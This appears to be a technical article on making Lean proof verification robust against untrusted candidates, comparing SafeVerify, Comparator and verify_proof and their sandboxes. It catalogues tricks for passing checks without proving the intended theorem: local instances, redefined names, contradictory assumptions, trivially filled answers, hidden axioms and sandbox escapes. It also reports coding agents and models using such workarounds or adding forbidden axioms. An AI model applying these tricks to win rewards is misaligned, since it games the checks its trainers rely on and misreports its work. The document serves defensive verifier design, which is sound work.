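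Readers on Hacker News compared Lean, whose kernel fills a directory of C++ files, with HOL Light, whose kernel is about 500 lines in a single file. HOL Light's kernel does almost no computation. If users want inductive types or recursive functions, code outside the kernel has to construct them from simpler logical steps, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in that code may make a construction fail, but it cannot by itself create a false theorem.

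The Collatz bug supports Paulson's point. If Lean 4 had kept the translation of nested types outside the kernel, as Lean 3 did, the kernel would have checked the translation's output. The equality bugs support his point too. They arose in machinery that the kernel needs because it computes with terms, and a kernel that does little computation needs less of that machinery.

Some of the readers defended the larger design. Lean and Rocq keep proofs as objects that other programs can recheck, and their users want definitions that can run as programs. Both systems therefore evaluate recursive functions in the kernel. Another reader, who is developing the proof assistant Practal, thought this choice was outdated. He preferred to start with a simple logic and add faster methods to the kernel only after proving them correct.

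That approach is attractive for a new system but would be hard to apply to Lean now. Without built-in arithmetic, a minimal kernel would need a proof for each step of a calculation, which would probably make Mathlib's export much larger. The resulting checker would be easier to trust but might be too slow to run on every candidate.

Lean's developers described the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a hole in Lean's underlying theory. In The Lean Language Reference, they promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent kernels. This does not answer Paulson's objection directly, but it is practical for a language with a large library that people already use. It would work best if some of the new kernels used different methods as well as different code. Even then, every kernel would have to implement the same large set of rules, which leaves many places where two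 of them could contain the same mistake.

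## Confirming that the proved theorem is the intended one

Statement comparison checks that the theorem a candidate proved, and every definition its statement uses, equals the reference. Running more kernels cannot show that the candidate proved the requested theorem, because a kernel checks each proof against the statement stored with it.

### How the same text can state a different theorem

The meaning of `a + b = b + a` depends on what comes earlier in the file, so matching the name `add_swap`, or even the line that states the theorem, is not enough to confirm that the intended theorem was proved.

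The plus sign works for many types, so Lean looks up its meaning for each one in an instance, a record of how a type supports an operation. For natural numbers, the library's instance `instAddNat` maps the plus sign to the function `Nat.add`. If a candidate declares a local instance that maps it to multiplication instead, `a + b = b + a` means that a × b = b × a. That theorem is true and its proof is valid, but it is not the theorem that was requested. The proof that Rute posted of the false-looking statement `1 + 0 = 0` also used a local instance. Lean's commands for displaying a theorem still showed `1 + 0 = 0`, so someone reading the output would not have noticed the change.

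A candidate can also change the notation or reuse a familiar name. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the service behind Axiom Math's proof checker, describes a file that defines its own function `sqrt`, which returns its input unchanged. The file then makes the short name `sqrt` refer to this function instead of the square root, so `sqrt 4 = 4` has a one-step proof.

Variables are a less obvious risk. Lean lets an author declare variables and assumptions once and use them in many later theorems. If the assumptions contradict each other, every theorem that includes them is true, because anything follows from a contradiction. `add_swap` might then be the theorem that if 0 = 1, then a + b = b + a. In December 2025 Rute listed inconsistent variables among the simple ways an AI system could make a proof look believable, though he said such problems had been rare so far.

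These changes are all visible in the elaborated term but not in the line that states the theorem. The term contains the full name of each instance and function and lists every assumption, so tools that compare statements work on terms.

### The statement and everything it reaches

Let T be the type of the theorem in the reference. Let R be the set of constants that T reaches, which means the constants in T, the constants in their types and bodies, and so on. The candidate passes if:

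Its theorem has the same name and the type T, and every constant in R has the same declaration in both environments.

The search for R works like an axiom audit, but it starts from the statement alone, so the test's result doesn't depend on how the candidate proved the theorem.

For `add_swap`, T contains `Nat`, equality and `instAddNat`, and the search continues from `instAddNat` to `Nat.add`. A local instance changes T because its name replaces `instAddNat`. A candidate that kept every name but changed the body of `Nat.add` would leave T unchanged, and only the comparison of declarations would catch it. If both conditions hold, the candidate's environment contains an exact copy of everything the reference's meaning depends on. A valid proof of the candidate's theorem is then a valid proof of the reference, however many lemmas and definitions the candidate adds.

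Rute (2025) points out in *FRO's new verifier* that once a tool has compared the two files, someone only has to check the mathematics of the smaller one, which contains the statement and its definitions. Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, notes that in August 2026 Anthropic published formal proofs of results about the Riemann zeta function that pass Comparator. A mathematician who trusts Comparator can judge what was proved from the reference statements, without reading the proofs.

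Comparing two environments is awkward in Lean, which normally works with a single environment that grows. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Carneiro suggested avoiding the comparison by having a trusted file define the statement as a named proposition. The candidate would build on that file, and the kernel would check that the candidate's theorem has the named proposition as its type. Rute objected that people don't usually train provers on theorems whose statement is a single name, and that the method becomes clumsy when the candidate also has to supply a definition. Carneiro agreed that the method wasn't great and added that it handles universe levels badly.

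*lean eval*, a benchmark built on Comparator, retains some of the idea. Solvers write their proofs in their own files. A fixed file, which they are not supposed to edit, connects their theorem to the one that Comparator checks.

### SafeVerify, Comparator and verify_proof

SafeVerify takes two .olean files, one compiled from the reference and one from the candidate. According to its page on Reservoir, it first replays the contents of both. It then checks that every declaration in the reference has a counterpart in the candidate with the same name, kind and type, so a definition, for example, cannot stand in for a theorem. If the reference contains a finished definition, the body must match too. SafeVerify also audits the candidate's axioms. PutnamBench has used it for some leaderboard submissions, and SafeVerify's developer has adapted it to the older Lean versions behind DeepSeek's and Kimina's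 published proofs so that others can recheck them.

SafeVerify compares the imported constants in a statement by name only and trusts the imported files. As with replay in its default mode, this is safe only if the verifier supplies the imports, which is the setting SafeVerify's developer had in mind.

Comparator works from exported text and compares everything the statement reaches, including declarations in libraries, but ignores the rest of the reference file. In October 2025 its developer, Henrik Böving, told Rute that the comparison itself, without the protective measures around it, took 176 lines of code. He also acknowledged that Comparator might miss a candidate that altered a basic definition the reference statement didn't use and then relied on it in the proof. This matters for definitions such as `Nat.add`, which Lean's kernel assumes to be correct, but Böving thought such an attack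 unlikely. According to the current documentation, *Comparator*, the tool now compares the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially even if the statement doesn't use them.

Axiom Math's verify_proof takes the reference and the candidate as source text. It requires the candidate to contain every declaration in the reference, with the same type and, for finished definitions, the same value. It also rejects `sorry`, nonstandard axioms and unsafe definitions. Axiom Math says the tool replaces the candidate's imports with a standard set by default, so the candidate cannot change the statement by importing something else. For the `sqrt` example, the tool reports a mismatch between the reference statement, √4 = 4, and the candidate's statement, which is about the other function.

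These rules also catch tricks that coding agents have tried. Xin and colleagues report that on FormalQualBench, a benchmark from Math Inc, the agents Codex and OpenCode submitted solutions that compiled only because of a workaround during elaboration. One solution added an axiom without the word "axiom" appearing in its source.

However, verify_proof does not replay the candidate's declarations, so an unchecked proof of exactly the right statement would still pass.

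| Tool | What it compares | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVerify | Every declaration in the reference file | The imports and the format of the .olean files |
| Comparator | The theorem's type and every declaration it reaches | The exporter and the sandbox |
| verify_proof | Every declaration in the reference text | The imports, and that the kernel checked the whole environment |

### Syntactic and definitional equality

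SafeVerify and Comparator require the two types to be syntactically equal, meaning they have the same structure and contain the same constants. A tool can instead require only definitional equality, as a kernel does when it compares types.

Suppose a candidate proves a + b = b + (a + 0) under the name `add_swap`. A syntactic comparison rejects it because the type contains an extra + 0. A definitional comparison accepts it because a + 0 reduces to a. If the candidate proves a + b = b + (0 + a), both comparisons reject it because 0 + a does not reduce to a.

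Accepting the first of these candidates is sound, because the kernel would accept the same proof for the reference statement. But the kernel works within one environment and a comparison involves two, so if the tool finds the same name in both types and doesn't unfold it, it still has to confirm that both files define the name the same way.

Definitional comparison can also take a very long time because it has to reduce terms, and it depends on more code, where an error could let a wrong statement through. Syntactic comparison is simple and fast, but it rejects some valid proofs. In the discussion of Comparator, Joseph Myers suggested that this could happen when a candidate has different imports, because Lean may then find the same instance by another route and produce terms that are definitionally but not syntactically equal. He also saw an advantage in the stricter test, because if a problem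 asks for a number, the answer should be a numeral such as 4 and not an expression that reduces to it.

verify_proof lets the user choose and reduces types by default. Axiom Math's documentation says that comparing types at face value is faster "but may very rarely reject valid proofs".

### Valid proofs that fail the comparison

Xin and colleagues compared the three tools on 1,000 real requests to their service. They turned off reduction in verify_proof to match the other two. verify_proof and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which both returned a verdict, and Comparator timed out on the other 62. verify_proof and SafeVerify agreed on 992 of 999.

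The 99.3% agreement rate overstates how well SafeVerify handles valid proofs, because most of the candidates were bad and every tool rejected them. verify_proof accepted only 58 of the 999, and SafeVerify rejected seven of those (12%), all of which Comparator accepted. A training system that used SafeVerify on the same mix of files would have withheld the reward from about one valid proof in eight.

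All seven rejections had the same cause. Lean lets an author mark a helper lemma as private, so that other files cannot use it by name. To keep private names from clashing, Lean adds the name of the module to each one. Suppose the reference file for `add_swap` contains a private lemma `step`. If the verifier compiles the reference as `Target` and the candidate as `Submission`, Lean stores the two copies of the lemma like this:

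```
_private.Target.0.step
_private.Submission.0.step
```

SafeVerify looks for the first name in the candidate, doesn't find it and rejects the file. The theorem `add_swap` is the same in both files, and its statement doesn't mention `step`. Comparator never looks for the helper `step` because the statement doesn't depend on it. Compiling both files under the same module name should avoid the problem, and so should removing from the reference any helper the statement doesn't need.

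The test provides weaker evidence about wrong acceptances. Xin and colleagues, who mostly work at Axiom Math, found no natural request that wrongly passed verify_proof. But the sample had only 58 acceptances, so the true share of invalid ones could be as high as 5% even though none was found. The users also had little reason to try to fool the tool, unlike a policy in training. And since the test ran without reduction, it does not cover the comparison that verify_proof makes by default.

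Even the narrower comparison that Comparator makes can reject a valid proof. In a discussion that Aniva (2025), in *Track checking function in Pantograph*, started about another comparison tool, Eric Wieser gave an example with this statement:

```lean
theorem foo : { (x, y) | x * y < 0 } = ∅ := by
  sorry
```

The theorem `foo` states that no pair of natural numbers has a negative product. To process the pair (x, y), Lean's elaborator creates an auxiliary definition that takes the pair apart, and names it `foo._match_1` after the theorem. If the candidate file first defines a set `bar` using the same pattern, Lean creates `bar._match_1` and reuses it when it reaches `foo`. The theorem's text and meaning are the same in both files, but the terms contain different names. Aniva at first said that Pantograph, the tool under discussion, would allow the extra definition, but later confirmed that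 it rejects the file. Böving said that Comparator and SafeVerify would reject it too.

Wieser thought the two terms were definitionally equal if one unfolded enough definitions, while Böving thought they were at best provably equal. Aniva then found that Pantograph could accept the example by unfolding every definition that appears in only one of the files, which supports Wieser's view in this case. Böving's advice was still "just don't do anything clever and reject", because he expected such tricks to cause trouble in a checker that people rely on. He later suggested keeping the target statement in a separate file as a definition that nobody edits, so that the candidate's other definitions cannot affect how Lean elaborates it.

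Böving's preference is right for a tool that decides who wins a prize, because an author whose proof is rejected can rename something and resubmit. But a policy in training receives only a reward of 0, with no explanation. If this happens whenever a helper definition resembles the theorem, the policy may learn to write fewer helper definitions.

How often this happens is unclear. Patel (2025, *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*) ran three language models as coding agents on several Lean benchmarks and used SafeVerify to check the proofs that compiled without `sorry`.

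| Model | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

In total, 39 of 371 proofs (about 11%) failed. Patel attributed most of the failures to `native_decide` and a few to extra axioms that Sonnet had added despite instructions not to. He gave no count of changed statements or false rejections. For these models, which had not been trained against SafeVerify, the axiom audit seems to have caught most of the failures.

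### Checking a proof without a reference

Sometimes there is no reference statement, for example when someone posts a proof of a theorem that nobody set as a problem. Oliver Dressler presented a tool for this situation, LeanParanoia, in the discussion that Patel started. According to its documentation (*LeanParanoia*), the tool replays the candidate's declarations, audits the axioms and looks for suspicious dependencies. It also rejects the file if the source contains phrases such as "local instance" or "local notation".

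This search is a poor substitute for statement comparison. It rejects some honest work, because mathematicians have good reasons to use local instances and notation. It also cannot show that the theorem is the intended one, because the tool has no record of the intended statement. The documentation acknowledges this and, for critical proofs, recommends a tool that uses a reference.

A reference can often be written afterwards. Rute suggested extracting one automatically from the finished proof, but Böving warned that generating a trusted file from an untrusted one can easily go wrong. If the candidate has changed the meaning of `+`, the extracted reference may contain the same change, and the two will match. Rute also suggested a better approach, which is to write the statement again without looking at the solution and then use the solution to prove it.

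### Problems that leave a definition open

Many problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all x with this property" or "decide whether this conjecture is true". For these problems, the reference contains an unfinished definition for the answer and a theorem that mentions it. The following example is slightly simplified from Comparator's documentation.

```lean
def answer : Prop := sorry

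theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

The problem's author wants the solver to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and prove that the choice is correct. But a solver can define the answer as the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem then reduces to the hypothesis being equivalent to itself, which is trivial to prove. The name and type of the definition match, the theorem's statement is unchanged, and the proof uses no extra axioms. *Comparator* therefore requires a further reviewer, possibly a person, for every solution that fills in a definition.

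The fault is in the problem statement, which leaves out part of what its author wants. In another example from the same documentation, the task is to give a number larger than 37, and 38 is a fully correct answer. An open definition is safe unless the author expects something that the theorem about it doesn't require, such as a simple or explicit answer. According to Axiom Math's documentation, verify_proof does not check the form of an answer, because what counts as a closed form is ambiguous and perhaps a philosophical question.

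For a yes-or-no conjecture, the author can avoid the open definition by writing two references, one for the conjecture and one for its negation, and accepting a proof of either. An option in verify_proof also checks the candidate against the negation. If the problem has an open answer, the negation is that no answer works, so a solver cannot disprove the problem just by choosing a bad answer.

For a numerical answer, Myers suggested putting the correct number in the verifier's reference and telling the solver to give the answer in that form. This doesn't work when an answer has many acceptable forms, and his example was the fourth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For such problems, someone has to judge whether the solver's description of the answer only restates the question.

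Another approach is to compare the submitted definition with a correct one. Rob Lewis, whose homework grader does this, explained the difficulties in *comparing declarations across environments* (2024). The grader has to prove that the student's definition equals the teacher's, and no algorithm can decide this for all definitions. The student's file and the teacher's could also use the same name for different auxiliary definitions. Carneiro suggested putting the teacher's whole file under a prefix that no student would use, so that Lean could load both files together.

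SafeVerify has a further weakness with open definitions. Suppose a reference leaves a function `f` open and contains a finished definition `g` that calls `f`. Because `g` depends on `sorry`, SafeVerify lets the candidate change the body of `g` too. If `g` states what `f` must do, the candidate can change that requirement. SafeVerify's Reservoir page explains this and recommends making `g` take a function as input, so that it no longer depends on `f`. Comparator avoids the problem by having the author list the open definitions by name.

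### Errors in the reference statement

If the reference statement is wrong, a theorem can match it exactly and its proof will still be rewarded, even though it is the wrong theorem. The best evidence on how often references are wrong comes from the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 (according to the abstract) or 399 (according to a passage in the main text) carry a mechanical certificate of a serious fault, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions.

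These figures are not error rates. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of MiniF2F, so one faulty problem can count several times. The 199 axioms in ProverBench make up half of the 398 certified faults. Most of the other findings are warnings. The checker looks for a risky pattern, such as division, and tries to prove it safe, for example by showing that the divisor is never zero. If it fails, it reports a warning, even though the statement may be correct.

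One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerned the smallest period of a repeating word. An early version of its Lean statement assumed that no number smaller than this period was also a period, but its definition always counted 0 as one. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could get full credit without doing any combinatorics.

In another case, the English problem statement already contained the mistake. ProverBench gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy through the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2 and y = 5, which do not satisfy the equation. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which gives the valid solution x = 1 and y = 4 for n = 1.

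Even experts can misjudge whether a difference between a formal statement and its source matters. A ProofNet statement about linear maps omits the textbook exercise's condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the omission because they say the theorem needs this condition. But the Lean statement is true without it, because the theorem holds for every vector space if one accepts the axiom of choice, and Lean's standard axioms include a form of that axiom.

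Wrong reference statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original problems, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Other reference statements are too weak and therefore easier to prove, and provers scored lower on a corrected version of ProofNet than on the original. The prover Aristotle solved problem 124 from a list of Paul Erdős's open problems, but the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

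Language models can help find such errors but produce many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. A simpler precaution is to turn off a Lean feature that silently treats an undeclared name as a new variable, so that Lean reports an error when a reference is mistyped. Otherwise, the typo can produce a valid statement of a different theorem.

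Trying to prove the negation of each reference can also expose false statements, since a valid disproof shows that the reference needs correcting. It doesn't expose statements that are true but too weak, which is the kind a policy can exploit. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it to catch those. The Lean Language Reference advises particular care with custom notation and instances, and notes that some external checkers can print a statement in a raw form unaffected by the file's own notation.

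## Running untrusted proofs in a sandbox and judging them outside it

A correct reference statement is no use if the candidate's code can overwrite it during compilation, before the comparison.

"Sandboxing" can refer to two different protections. One isolates the candidate's code from the rest of the machine, including other candidates' files. The other isolates it from the process that decides whether the proof passes.

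A sandbox doesn't protect the verdict if the whole verifier runs inside it with the candidate. Suppose a developer gives the sandbox no network access and deletes it after each candidate. A candidate for `add_swap` can then do no lasting harm, but its code still runs alongside the code that forms the verdict. It could put an unchecked `add_swap` in the environment or print the line that the training system treats as a pass, and the reward would be wrong even though the sandbox worked as intended.

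Replay has the opposite weakness. It reaches its verdict in a new process but does nothing to restrict the candidate's code during compilation.

AXLE, the service behind Axiom Math's verify_proof, protects the machine that runs a proof but not the verdict on that proof. According to Xin and colleagues, each request runs in its own sandboxed process, which cannot use the network or write files. Definitions, options and memory do not carry over between requests, and a crash or an endless loop affects only the request that caused it. This isolation is an advantage over servers that send many candidates through one long-running Lean process.

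But verify_proof is itself a Lean metaprogram, and it trusts the environment that the candidate leaves behind. Xin and colleagues give an example that installs a proof of `False` with kernel checking turned off, and verify_proof accepts it. They have not seen this in real requests, and Axiom Math does not expect to close the gap. Leaving it open is reasonable for customers checking their own proofs, but less so for reinforcement learning, which Xin and colleagues list among AXLE's main uses.

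### Comparator's steps

Comparator provides both protections. It sandboxes both the candidate's code and the program that loads the resulting compiled file, and only text comes out. *Comparator* gives the steps in this order.

| Step | What it can read and write | Failure it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Build the reference | Reads all files; writes to `/dev` and the project's `.lake` folder | None expected, because the user trusts the reference |
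| Export the reference | Reads all files; writes only to `/dev` | None expected |
| Build the candidate | Same as building the reference | The candidate's code changes the reference, the checker or other files |
| Export the candidate | Same as exporting the reference | A malformed .olean file takes over the program that loads it |
| Compare the statements | Works on the two exports, outside the sandbox | The candidate proves a different theorem, or none |
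| Audit the axioms | Works on the candidate's export, outside the sandbox | The proof is unfinished or uses an extra axiom |
| Replay the proof | Works on the candidate's export, in Comparator's own process | A declaration never went through the kernel |
| Run nanoda (optional) | Reads the same export, outside the sandbox | Lean's kernel has a bug that nanoda does not share |

The `.lake` folder holds compiled files, so Lean has to be able to write there. `/dev` is where Linux programs find devices.

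Sandboxing the reference is an extra precaution that adds little overhead, but the order of the steps matters more. Comparator builds and exports the reference before the candidate's code first runs, so that run cannot change what the candidate has to prove.

The export also limits what a successful attack can achieve. Even if the candidate takes over the exporter and controls the text it writes, that text passes only if it contains a theorem called `add_swap` with the right statement, only allowed axioms and a proof that the kernel accepts. Any text that passes therefore contains a valid proof, even if the candidate's source had nothing like it. The verdict depends on a faithful export only for the reference.

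Henrik Böving gave a similar reason for the design in the 2025 discussion with Rute. A hostile compiled file can at worst take over the export process, which can only send input to the verifier. If both ran in one process, the file might make the verifier print "accept".

Lean's record of kernel bugs supports separating the running of proofs from the judging of them. Besides the free-variable bug that Hulin found, the Lean 4.33.0 release notes list two soundness bugs that did not affect Comparator: a fault in the module system, and a clash between a user's names and the kernel's internal names.

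Comparator replays proofs in its own process, which might seem to be an exception to the separation between running proofs and judging them. According to its documentation, this is acceptable because the worst outcome is that the kernel accepts a bad proof, which could equally happen in another process. This reasoning is convincing only if checking a proof cannot corrupt the memory of the checking process.

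That condition did not hold until September 2026. Lean counts the references to each object to determine when to free its memory, and this count could overflow. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a specially constructed input could trigger the overflow to corrupt the official kernel's memory and prove `False`. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime system, the code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs, were unaffected.

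The process that runs the kernel also compares the statements and reports the result, so corrupted memory could in principle do more than change the kernel's answer. The release notes describe only a proof of `False`, and Lean now prevents the overflow, but a second sandbox around the judge, with a memory limit, would still be a sensible precaution. It would also guard against proofs that use too many resources. Before 4.34.0, a short proof could make the kernel compute a number many gigabytes in size. The kernel now stops at 128 MB by default.

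### landrun and Landlock

Comparator's documentation describes a sandbox based on landrun, a command-line program that starts another program and restricts it to a list of files it may read, write or run. Linux enforces the list through Landlock, a feature that lets a program give up some of its permissions without administrator rights. The program cannot get those permissions back, and every program it starts has the same limits.

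This is much more reliable than searching the candidate's source for suspicious words. Linux checks each attempt to open a file when it happens, so the check applies however the code was written, even if a tactic generated it during compilation.

The sandbox requires Landlock, however. Lean Eval, the benchmark built on Comparator, warns in its security notes that landrun's "best-effort" mode silently runs programs without a sandbox if the Linux system does not support Landlock. Comparator would then compile the candidate with no protection, and nobody would notice from the results because an honest proof would still pass.

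The benchmark's maintainers therefore test the sandbox before every submission. A harmless test file tries to write to five places, only one of them inside the permitted folder, and the test passes only if that write succeeds and the other four fail. Anyone who runs Comparator for training could use the same test, since it would catch a wrong setting as well as a missing feature.

landrun also has a known vulnerability, which Comparator's documentation expects Linux 7.1 to fix. As interim protection, users start Comparator through systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, with a setting that blocks one kind of communication between programs on the same machine. Someone who skips this and starts Comparator directly will normally see the same verdicts, so a training system should enforce the setting in its own scripts.

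The sandbox's Landrun rules let the candidate's code read every file that the user can read. This cannot make an invalid proof valid, but if the machine stores known solutions, the code could find and copy one. The proof would pass every check, so training would reward copying. A training system should keep solutions, passwords and other candidates' work off the machine that compiles proofs.

Passwords can also reach a program through environment variables, the settings it receives when it starts. Lean Eval's maintainers put fake secrets among these settings and check that none reaches the candidate. Their test allows five named variables and fails if the candidate receives any other, so it also catches kinds of secrets that nobody thought to list.

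### What Comparator assumes

Comparator's guarantee rests on six assumptions. Two are that landrun and lean4export are installed where Comparator can find them, and that Lean's kernel is correct. With nanoda turned on, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct. The other four assumptions concern the machine and the files on it.

The user must trust everything the reference imports and the files that tell Lean how to build the project. Otherwise the reference could use altered definitions, and the comparison would confirm that the candidate uses the same ones. Downloading a compiled copy of Mathlib is acceptable if the user trusts that nobody has changed it.

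The candidate and any other untrusted files must not have been compiled in the same place before, because their code could have changed the reference during that compilation. This rule worried Boris Alexeev, who has used AI to prove several of Erdős's problems, when Rute (2025) asked for users' experiences in *Does anyone use Comparator?* Alexeev works on a proof for a long time and has usually compiled parts of it already.

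Rute answered that an author can still compile a proof as often as necessary under this rule, provided that someone keeps the reference elsewhere and brings the two files together on a fresh machine for the final check. Chris Henson suggested deleting the `.lake` folder or making a fresh copy of the project. A fresh copy is safer, because deleting compiled files does not repair a changed source file.

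In December 2025, Rute also thought that the attacks that motivated this rule were beyond the AI of the time and almost all Lean users. By July 2026, language models had helped people find soundness bugs in several kernels, so a training system should not rely on his estimate.

The same rule applies to Comparator's own earlier runs. A candidate can write to `.lake`, which normally contains the project's compiled copy of Mathlib. If the next run uses the same folder, its reference may import a version of Mathlib that the previous candidate altered. Each candidate therefore needs a clean copy of the project.

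The third assumption about the machine is that the candidate does not escape the sandbox. Users can avoid relying on landrun for compilation by building the candidate on another machine and giving Comparator the complete `.lake` folder. Comparator then does not recompile the candidate, but it still has to load the untrusted `.olean` file to export it, so the sandbox remains useful for that step.

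The user who runs Comparator must not have administrator rights, because they would make any escape from the sandbox far more damaging. This requirement is easy to overlook on rented machines and in containers, where programs often run as the administrator by default.

The Lean Language Reference also lists the assumption that the code connecting Comparator's steps is correct. This code is short, but a mistake in it could make every other check irrelevant.

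### The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The false proof that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 shows why an editor's check marks are not enough. The company's researchers found the underlying fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The fault was in Lean's string code, not its kernel, and a result from compiled code had entered the proof as an extra axiom.

A judge outside the candidate's process receives only the exported proof, where the extra axiom is visible. Trail of Bits published the theorem's list of axioms but no results from Comparator, nanoda or other checkers. Most of those results can still be predicted from the checkers' rules.

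| Check | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Accepts | It replays the proof but does not restrict axioms |
| SafeVerify | Rejects | It does not allow extra axioms |
| verify_proof | Rejects | It allows only the three standard axioms |
| Comparator, with the three standard axioms allowed | Rejects | The axiom audit finds a fourth |
| nanoda | Depends on the user's settings | The user chooses which axioms to allow |

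A judge outside the candidate's process still needs an axiom audit, as leanchecker's expected result shows. Böving made this point in October 2025, when he said that `native_decide` would be "as exploitable as ever" for anyone who allowed its axiom. Although verify_proof does not separate the verdict from the candidate's code, it should reject this proof because the proof declares its extra axiom openly. A candidate that also tampered with the environment could hide the axiom.

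The string fault is a stronger argument for separation because it also involved a memory error. According to Lean's release notes, the function could keep using memory that Lean had already freed. Any Lean file could call the function, so banning definitions marked `unsafe` would not have blocked it. A program that misuses memory this way may be able to change other data in its process, including the environment and the messages that report success. Trail of Bits did not describe such an attack, but in Comparator's pipeline it would have corrupted the sandboxed build, not the process that judges the proof.

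The real formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gets the same check marks in the editor as the false one, but its list of axioms is different. Anthropic reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems, uses only the three standard axioms and passes two independent external checkers, Comparator and nanoda. Comparator is not fully independent, because it uses Lean's own kernel, but it provides a separate judge and an audit that would have stopped the false proof.

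### Lean Eval's threat model

The Lean Eval benchmark's security notes, written in about May 2026, describe the assumed attacker as a solver who controls the proof file and its helper files. Each run takes everything else from a clean copy, including the reference, the build files, the Lean version and Comparator's settings. The attacker succeeds by escaping the sandbox, getting credit for an unproved theorem or reading another solver's private submission.

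The maintainers checked whether each of 18 steps in an evaluation runs the candidate's code, and found that only the sandboxed build does. A small change could make any of the other steps dangerous, including unpacking the submission, downloading Mathlib and starting Comparator. This had already happened in April 2026, when a change made the preparation script build files that the solver controlled before Comparator had set up its sandbox. Comparator was working correctly, but it could not protect against a script that ran before it. The maintainers reversed the change in May.

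The maintainers also considered whether a candidate could leave a program running after the build to replace the compiled file before Comparator exported it. They tried to start several common system programs from inside the sandbox, and every attempt failed. They concluded that the attack was structurally impossible, but testing a few programs is not enough to establish that. They recognise that the result depends on the current settings and ask for a new test after every update to landrun, Comparator or Lean.

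Even a successful replacement would not be enough to pass a false proof, because the new file would still have to go through export, comparison, the axiom audit and replay. The greater danger is that a leftover program could interfere with later candidates on the same machine. Stopping every remaining process and discarding the working folder after each candidate protects against this too.

The maintainers also pin Comparator, landrun, the exporter and other dependencies to exact versions, and an automatic check blocks changes that would let any of them update unnoticed. This protects the judge against a tampered update, but someone then has to install security fixes deliberately.

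The notes list using a single kernel as a weakness. The benchmark had nanoda turned off because of a problem with its string handling, so a soundness bug in Lean's kernel could have let a false proof earn credit. The Collatz bug, about two months later, was such a bug. According to the benchmark's newer documentation, *lean eval*, every submission must now pass both kernels.

Lean Eval's maintainers expect solvers to attack the system and design the evaluation around that, while Axiom Math expects AXLE's clients to be honest and mainly protects them from one another's accidents. AXLE has handled over 500 million requests, so this protection has had far more use than most research software. A service could combine the two designs by compiling every candidate in its own sandboxed process, as AXLE does, and sending only the exported proof to a judge outside the sandbox.

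### Installing Comparator and the Linux requirement

These protections help only if people use them. In December 2025, Rute asked whether anyone used Comparator and suspected that nobody did. Alexeev checked his proofs by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". Thomas Zhu said the team behind Seed-Prover, a prover that reports benchmark results, had used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify. The team looked for errors and `sorry` warnings, audited the axioms and, for final results, compared the theorem's type with the original.

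Rute found the landrun requirement "quite onerous". Landrun needs Linux and the programming language Go, and nothing else in Lean's ecosystem requires either. Comparator includes a stand-in for landrun, but the documentation offers it only for development on other systems. Anyone who used it to judge real candidates would be running the rest of the pipeline without a sandbox.

Mismatched versions also caused trouble. James Hanson, an expert whose malformed object got past SafeVerify that January, was looking for weaknesses but spent much of a day on installation. He first had difficulty arranging the files, then got an error about an incompatible header. Böving explained that the exporter had to come from the same version of Lean as the project. Hanson put all the parts on the same release candidate, but the error remained until he went back to an older version.

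Zhu suggested publishing a matching version of Comparator for every version of Lean. The next day Kim Morrison tagged matching versions of Comparator and lean4export for the current release candidate and said that this would happen automatically for future Lean releases.

According to *lean eval*, Lean's developers now include Comparator, the exporter, Lean's checker and nanoda in the Lean versions that the benchmark supports, 4.35.0 and a release candidate of 4.36.0. Users no longer have to build these tools separately, and the exporter and checker always match the Lean release, which removes the cause of most version errors.

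The benchmark has also replaced landrun with bubblewrap, another Linux sandboxing program. Landrun leaves all files visible and blocks forbidden access, while bubblewrap gives the sandboxed program its own view of the file system, with only what has been added to it. The benchmark includes the shared libraries in this view as read-only. The script that starts Comparator also stops it from looking for programs in folders that a candidate could have changed.

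Installing the benchmark's recommended version of bubblewrap requires a C compiler and several build tools. On Ubuntu 24.04, the installer may also need administrator rights to add a security profile, although Comparator should then run without them. The change removes the need for Go, but the sandbox still requires Linux, so macOS and Windows users need a physical or virtual Linux machine for the final check.

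## What each check costs in time and throughput

Someone checking one important theorem can wait an hour for the result. A training run may need to check a thousand candidate proofs before each model update, so even a few extra seconds per proof matter.

Latency is how long one request takes, and throughput is how many requests a machine finishes per second. If a machine always has n requests in progress, the two are related as follows:

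> mean latency = n ÷ throughput

This makes it possible to work out mean times that a published table leaves out.

### The parts of one verdict

Some steps of a hardened pipeline repeat the same work for every candidate, so a server could do that work once. The table shows for which steps this is safe.

| Part | Can candidates share it? | Limit on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting Lean and loading Mathlib | Yes | No candidate may change the copy that others use |
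| Building and exporting the reference | Yes, for all rollouts on one theorem | The export must be stored where no candidate can write |
| Elaborating the candidate | No | Each candidate is different, and its code runs at this point |
| Exporting the candidate | No | The exporter loads an untrusted file |
| Replaying the library's declarations | Only if the verifier trusts its copy of the library | A replay from an empty environment repeats this work every time |
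| Replaying the candidate's own declarations | No | They are new each time |
| Comparing statements and auditing axioms | No | Both depend on the candidate |
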